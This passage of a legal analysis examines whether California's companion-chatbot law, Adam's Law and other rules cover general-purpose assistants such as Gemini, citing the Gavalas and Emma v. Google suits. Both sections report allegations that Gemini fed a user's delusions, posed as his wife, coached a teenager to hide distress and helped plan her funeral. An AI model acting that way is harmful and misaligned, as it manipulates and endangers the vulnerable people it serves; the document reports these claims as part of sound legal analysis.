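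Whether general-purpose assistants should have the same safeguards as companion chatbots probably depends on the safeguard. Requiring every chatbot to give crisis-line referrals would barely affect other users, since a programmer never sees a referral meant for someone else. A daily time limit would stop the programmer from working, so it is much easier to justify for an app that people use only for company.

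### California's definition

California's companion-chatbot law mostly takes the first view. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, eleven days after Jonathan died, and most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass Berry. California courts don't apply a new statute to earlier events unless the legislature clearly intended it, so Joel Gavalas almost certainly can't sue under this law.

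The definition is in section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) reproduces. The table applies that definition to the Gemini that Jonathan allegedly used.

| Part of the definition | Does it fit Gemini? |
|---|---|
| An AI system with a natural-language interface | Yes |
| Gives adaptive, human-like responses | Almost certainly, especially by voice |
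| Is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features | Probably, if it can act as a user's wife |
| Can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions | Probably, at least since Google made memory automatic in August 2025 |
| Exclusion for bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance | Probably doesn't apply, because people also use Gemini for stories and personal talk |
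| Exclusion for video-game bots that can discuss only the game | Doesn't apply |
| Exclusion for stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant | Doesn't apply to a phone app, and applies to a speaker only if it sustains no relationship and is unlikely to stir emotions |

The most important word is "capable", where the legislators could have written "designed" or "marketed". The exclusions also suggest that the law covers more than apps sold as friends, because a law limited to those apps would not need to exempt office software or smart speakers. An earlier draft excluded only customer-service bots, according to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the legislators added exemptions for useful tools before passing the bill, but none for general-purpose assistants.

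Lawyers have disagreed about whether California's companion chatbot law covers general-purpose assistants. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) says it covers systems "designed" for human-like social interaction, though the law's definition doesn't use that word. Bass Berry thinks "utility-focused bots" are exempt. But VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that the bill might cover virtual assistants, and LAist listed ChatGPT among the chatbots it would regulate.

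Google's best argument is probably that the word "companion" must limit which chatbots the law covers. A judge might doubt that the legislature meant to regulate almost every capable chatbot as a companion, and could read "meeting a user's social needs" as describing a product's purpose. Google could also argue that "productivity" covers Gemini's ordinary uses. The word "only" makes that argument difficult, unless the judge considers how Google intends people to use Gemini and ignores how they actually use it.

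### What the California law requires

An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California, must tell them it isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was. The operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include crisis referrals, and must publish the details. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

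Users the operator knows are minors get more protection, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Even if the law had been in force, it might have done little for Jonathan. A notice that Gemini wasn't human would have been consistent with his delusion, and he was too old for the break reminders. Google says Gemini gave him crisis referrals. The law doesn't mention delusions. His family could have argued that a protocol for "preventing" suicide content must do more than add a phone number to such content, but the duty is to maintain a protocol, and it isn't clear that a single failure would breach that duty.

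Google might cite these modest duties as the legislature's judgment about what chatbot companies owe adults. The law largely rules out that argument. Its duties expressly add to those under other laws, so a company can comply with it and still be negligent.

### *Emma v. Google*

The suit over a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, called Emma in court papers, is the most direct test of the definition so far. It is the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into its low-cost Chromebook laptops, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

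Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but not Google's search engine. She allegedly came across AI Mode, a search feature that runs on Gemini, when it appeared in response to an ordinary search. She began using it heavily in December 2025. Her lawyers say that before then she was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness.

The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced her she had several serious psychological disorders, gave her information about ending her life and coached her to hide her distress from her family. According to the EdTech Law Center, she asked Gemini how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI. On 13 February 2026 she started a Google document titled "Funeral", and Gemini allegedly helped her plan the service over the next month.

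The school's monitoring software flagged the document on 17 March. The warning reached Emma's parents through a former counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still receiving alerts because of a setup error. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the account and saw Emma writing a suicide note. Her father intervened, and Emma survived.

Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that Google's products never issued "an alert of any kind". The complaint also cites tests by KORA, a nonprofit research project, in which Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. Google told AFP, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to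 bypass them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma could "keep going back over and over" anyway.

Reports disagree about when and where her parents sued. They filed in Santa Clara County Superior Court, a state court, on Monday 2 November 2026. Bot Mutiny and a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) both give that date, but the EdTech Law Center gives 4 November, the day it announced the suit. The case moved to federal court in California, also on 4 November, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The complaint's file name on the lawyers' site is consistent with this, because it labels the document as an attachment to the first docket entry, where a state complaint normally appears after such a move.

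The case may not stay in federal court. Federal law generally stops a company from moving a case out of its home state's courts just because the two sides come from different states. Some defendants avoid that rule by moving the case before being formally served. If Google did this, the family had 30 days to object, and no news outlet has reported whether they did.

Emma's parents make eight claims, most of them for product liability and negligence. The eighth is under the companion-chatbot law, but it might not produce a clear answer about general-purpose assistants, for three reasons.

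AI Mode is harder to classify as a companion chatbot than the Gemini app. Google can describe it as a tool for analysing sources, and may deny that it sustained a relationship across sessions. If a court decides that even a search feature can be a companion, the Gemini app almost certainly is one too. If Emma loses on this point, whether the app is a companion will remain undecided.

Emma also lives in North Carolina. California courts presume that their state's laws don't apply to events elsewhere unless the legislature says so, and this law defines an operator by its users "in the state". A judge could reject the claim for that reason without deciding what a companion chatbot is. The family's best response is probably that Google made the important decisions in California.

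Finally, the family has to connect the injury to a specific violation, and Emma's age helps them do that. Google presumably knows that an account issued by a school for younger students belongs to a minor, and Emma was allegedly talking to Gemini late into the night. The court can therefore ask whether the break reminders ever appeared.

Another suit under the same law, reported in December, will probably be less relevant to assistants. A California mother is suing Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a chatbot app known for sexual role play, over her nine-year-old daughter's use of it, according to Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* that the girl allegedly found the app through a YouTube advert. PolyBuzz is clearly a companion chatbot, so any dispute about Google is more likely to concern its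 role in advertising or supplying the app.

### Newer laws and the gaps in them

California has since gone much further for children. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot, even though Raine used ChatGPT and the California State Senate, in its announcement, blames "coaching by ChatGPT" for his death. It would be very strange if the law named after him didn't cover the chatbot he used.

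The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) exempts employers who provide a companion chatbot only to their staff for work. Few employers offer staff chatbots built for companionship, so the exemption makes sense only if the definition includes general-purpose assistants. This further evidence is strong for Adam's Law but weaker for the 2025 law, because courts give limited weight to legislators' later views of an earlier law. On the same day, Newsom signed a law on chatbots in toys that amends section 22601 itself, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), but Emma's chats took place before that change.

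Much of what Adam's Law restricts for children resembles what Gemini allegedly did with Jonathan. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child or excessively flattering the child. Memory between conversations must generally be off by default, and the default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day. Joel Gavalas could cite the law to show that such safeguards are feasible, while Google could reply that the legislature chose to impose them only for children. Some adults may get these protections anyway, because a company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply most of them to everyone.

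Under California's law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has already died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These requirements are weaker than Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An earlier version of the bill required companies to notify linked parents within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

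New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares the law's transparency and safety rules with California's. Google can argue more strongly that Gemini is exempt under New York's wording than under California's, though a plaintiff could answer that memory and an emotionally responsive voice are also design choices.

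Two bipartisan Senate bills introduced in 2025 would cover assistants based on what they can do. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and penalise companies that knowingly or recklessly offer any chatbot that encourages suicide. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass them.

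Britain's Online Safety Act has a different gap. Parliament passed it in 2023 mainly to regulate search engines and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets people talk only to the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. Gemini can search the web, so the act probably covers it at least when it does. A lonely person's protection may therefore depend on whether the chatbot looked something up, which makes little sense.

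The British government said in February 2026 that it would make all chatbot providers follow the act's rules on illegal content. That alone might not cover a case like Jonathan's, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain only if someone intends it. Under the act, the relevant state of mind for a bot's content is that of whoever controls the bot, and nobody has suggested that anyone at Google wanted Jonathan to die.

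The European Union has answered one of the questions in *Gavalas* with a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But under its preamble, information isn't a product, so Google could still argue in Europe that the harm came from Gemini's words, not its software.

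### What a ruling for the family could require

A jury would decide whether Gemini's design was defective or Google was careless. A verdict for the family wouldn't specify which safeguards Google should have had, so other makers would have to work out what would have been enough. Four possible duties come up repeatedly in the arguments about this case, and all of them look different at the scale of the Gemini app, which Alphabet said in October 2026 had passed a billion monthly users.

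The mildest duty would be to break character when a user seems to have stopped treating a story as fiction. A plain answer when Jonathan asked whether they were role-playing might have helped him, and the same duty would only briefly interrupt a novelist. But Gemini reportedly did step out of the story several times, and he brought it back into the story. A stricter rule would stop an account from reviving the persona for some time, but a writer flagged by mistake could then lose a character she had spent months developing. The company would also hold a record suggesting that a user was delusional, which is sensitive information even when it is wrong.

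Ending the conversation would interrupt the story more reliably, as long as the next chat didn't resume it from memory. It might also give a frightened or sleepless person a chance to call someone. But it could leave a lonely user with nobody to talk to, and a person who believes the chatbot is his wife may grieve as if she had died. It would probably be safer to end the role play and continue with a plain, supportive conversation, but that works only if the model stays out of character.

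Human review could catch what software misses, such as a suicide plan phrased as a journey to another world. The workload depends almost entirely on what triggers a review. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 people out of a billion. Suppose a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would find 630,000 people who might need help and flag about ten million who didn't, so roughly 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. Checking every alarm for ten minutes would take about 12,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people in no danger.

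If Google reviewed only the 1 in 100,000 accounts with the most worrying flags, about a dozen people could do the work. Far fewer users would lose their privacy, but reviewers would miss most of those at risk. Only Google can work out whether 38 flags in five weeks would have put Jonathan in that small group. If so, the company will find it hard to argue that reviewing his account was impractical. Any duty to review accounts could still discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, including some who would have received good advice.

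Contacting someone else is the most intrusive option, though it may have saved Emma. Her parents could step in at once because they had authority over her and access to her account. With an adult, whom to contact is much less clear. Gemini had allegedly told Jonathan that his father, Joel, was a foreign agent, so a message to Joel might have confirmed Jonathan's fears or brought help in time. Other users could be afraid of the relative a company contacts.

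California doesn't require even psychiatrists to warn an adult patient's parents of a suicide risk. An appeals court refused to impose that duty in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), partly to protect the confidentiality of treatment, although the state's supreme court had held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Google isn't a therapist and has even less basis for judging who is in danger.

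The argument for calling the police is stronger when other people are at risk, as they allegedly were when Jonathan drove to the storage centre armed. But even a tiny rate of false alarms could send armed officers to thousands of people who are only writing thrillers, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone who really is delusional. A duty to report only specific, imminent threats, and only after a person has reviewed them, would avoid many of these false alarms.

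### What each outcome would change for other companies

Court rulings could push technology companies to tighten their safeguards even if Congress does nothing, as Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) pointed out. But a trial judge's ruling in *Gavalas* wouldn't bind other judges.

If the judge dismisses the case, the effect on other chatbot makers will depend on her reasons. If she rules that the family described the product badly, the main effect would be that later plaintiffs write better complaints. A ruling that nobody can sue over words exchanged with a general-purpose assistant would help OpenAI and Anthropic far more, because their lawyers would cite it in every similar case. It would also give companies a reason to avoid selling their chatbots as companions.

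The family could appeal a final dismissal to the Ninth Circuit. A published opinion from that court would bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, and would settle much of the dispute over the First Amendment and Section 230 for them. On product liability and negligence, the Ninth Circuit would only be predicting state law, and California's courts could disagree. It could instead ask the California Supreme Court to decide the state-law question, and that court's answer would bind every court applying California law.

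If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, Google will normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal. The ruling would affect other companies sooner. Plaintiffs' lawyers would copy the claims that survived, and chatbot makers would have to assume that a court might order them to hand over their safety tests and flagging records. That could encourage better testing, but it could also make cautious lawyers reluctant to let engineers write down what they find.

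A settlement would set no precedent, and the amount Google paid might stay confidential. It could include changes to Gemini, but competitors would not have to adopt them. It would also end the chance of an appeal, as the settlement in Megan Garcia's case did.

A jury's verdict wouldn't be a precedent either, though a large award would probably change how companies and their insurers judge the risk. The verdict could matter more to Google, because under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) a federal judge can sometimes stop a defendant from disputing an issue again after losing on it at trial. If a jury found the design of Gemini 2.5 Pro defective, another family harmed by the same design might not have to prove the defect again. If Google won, that family could still sue, because it would not have had a chance to argue its own case. Other chatbot makers could contest every issue, and only an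 appeal from the verdict could produce a rule that binds the courts hearing their cases.
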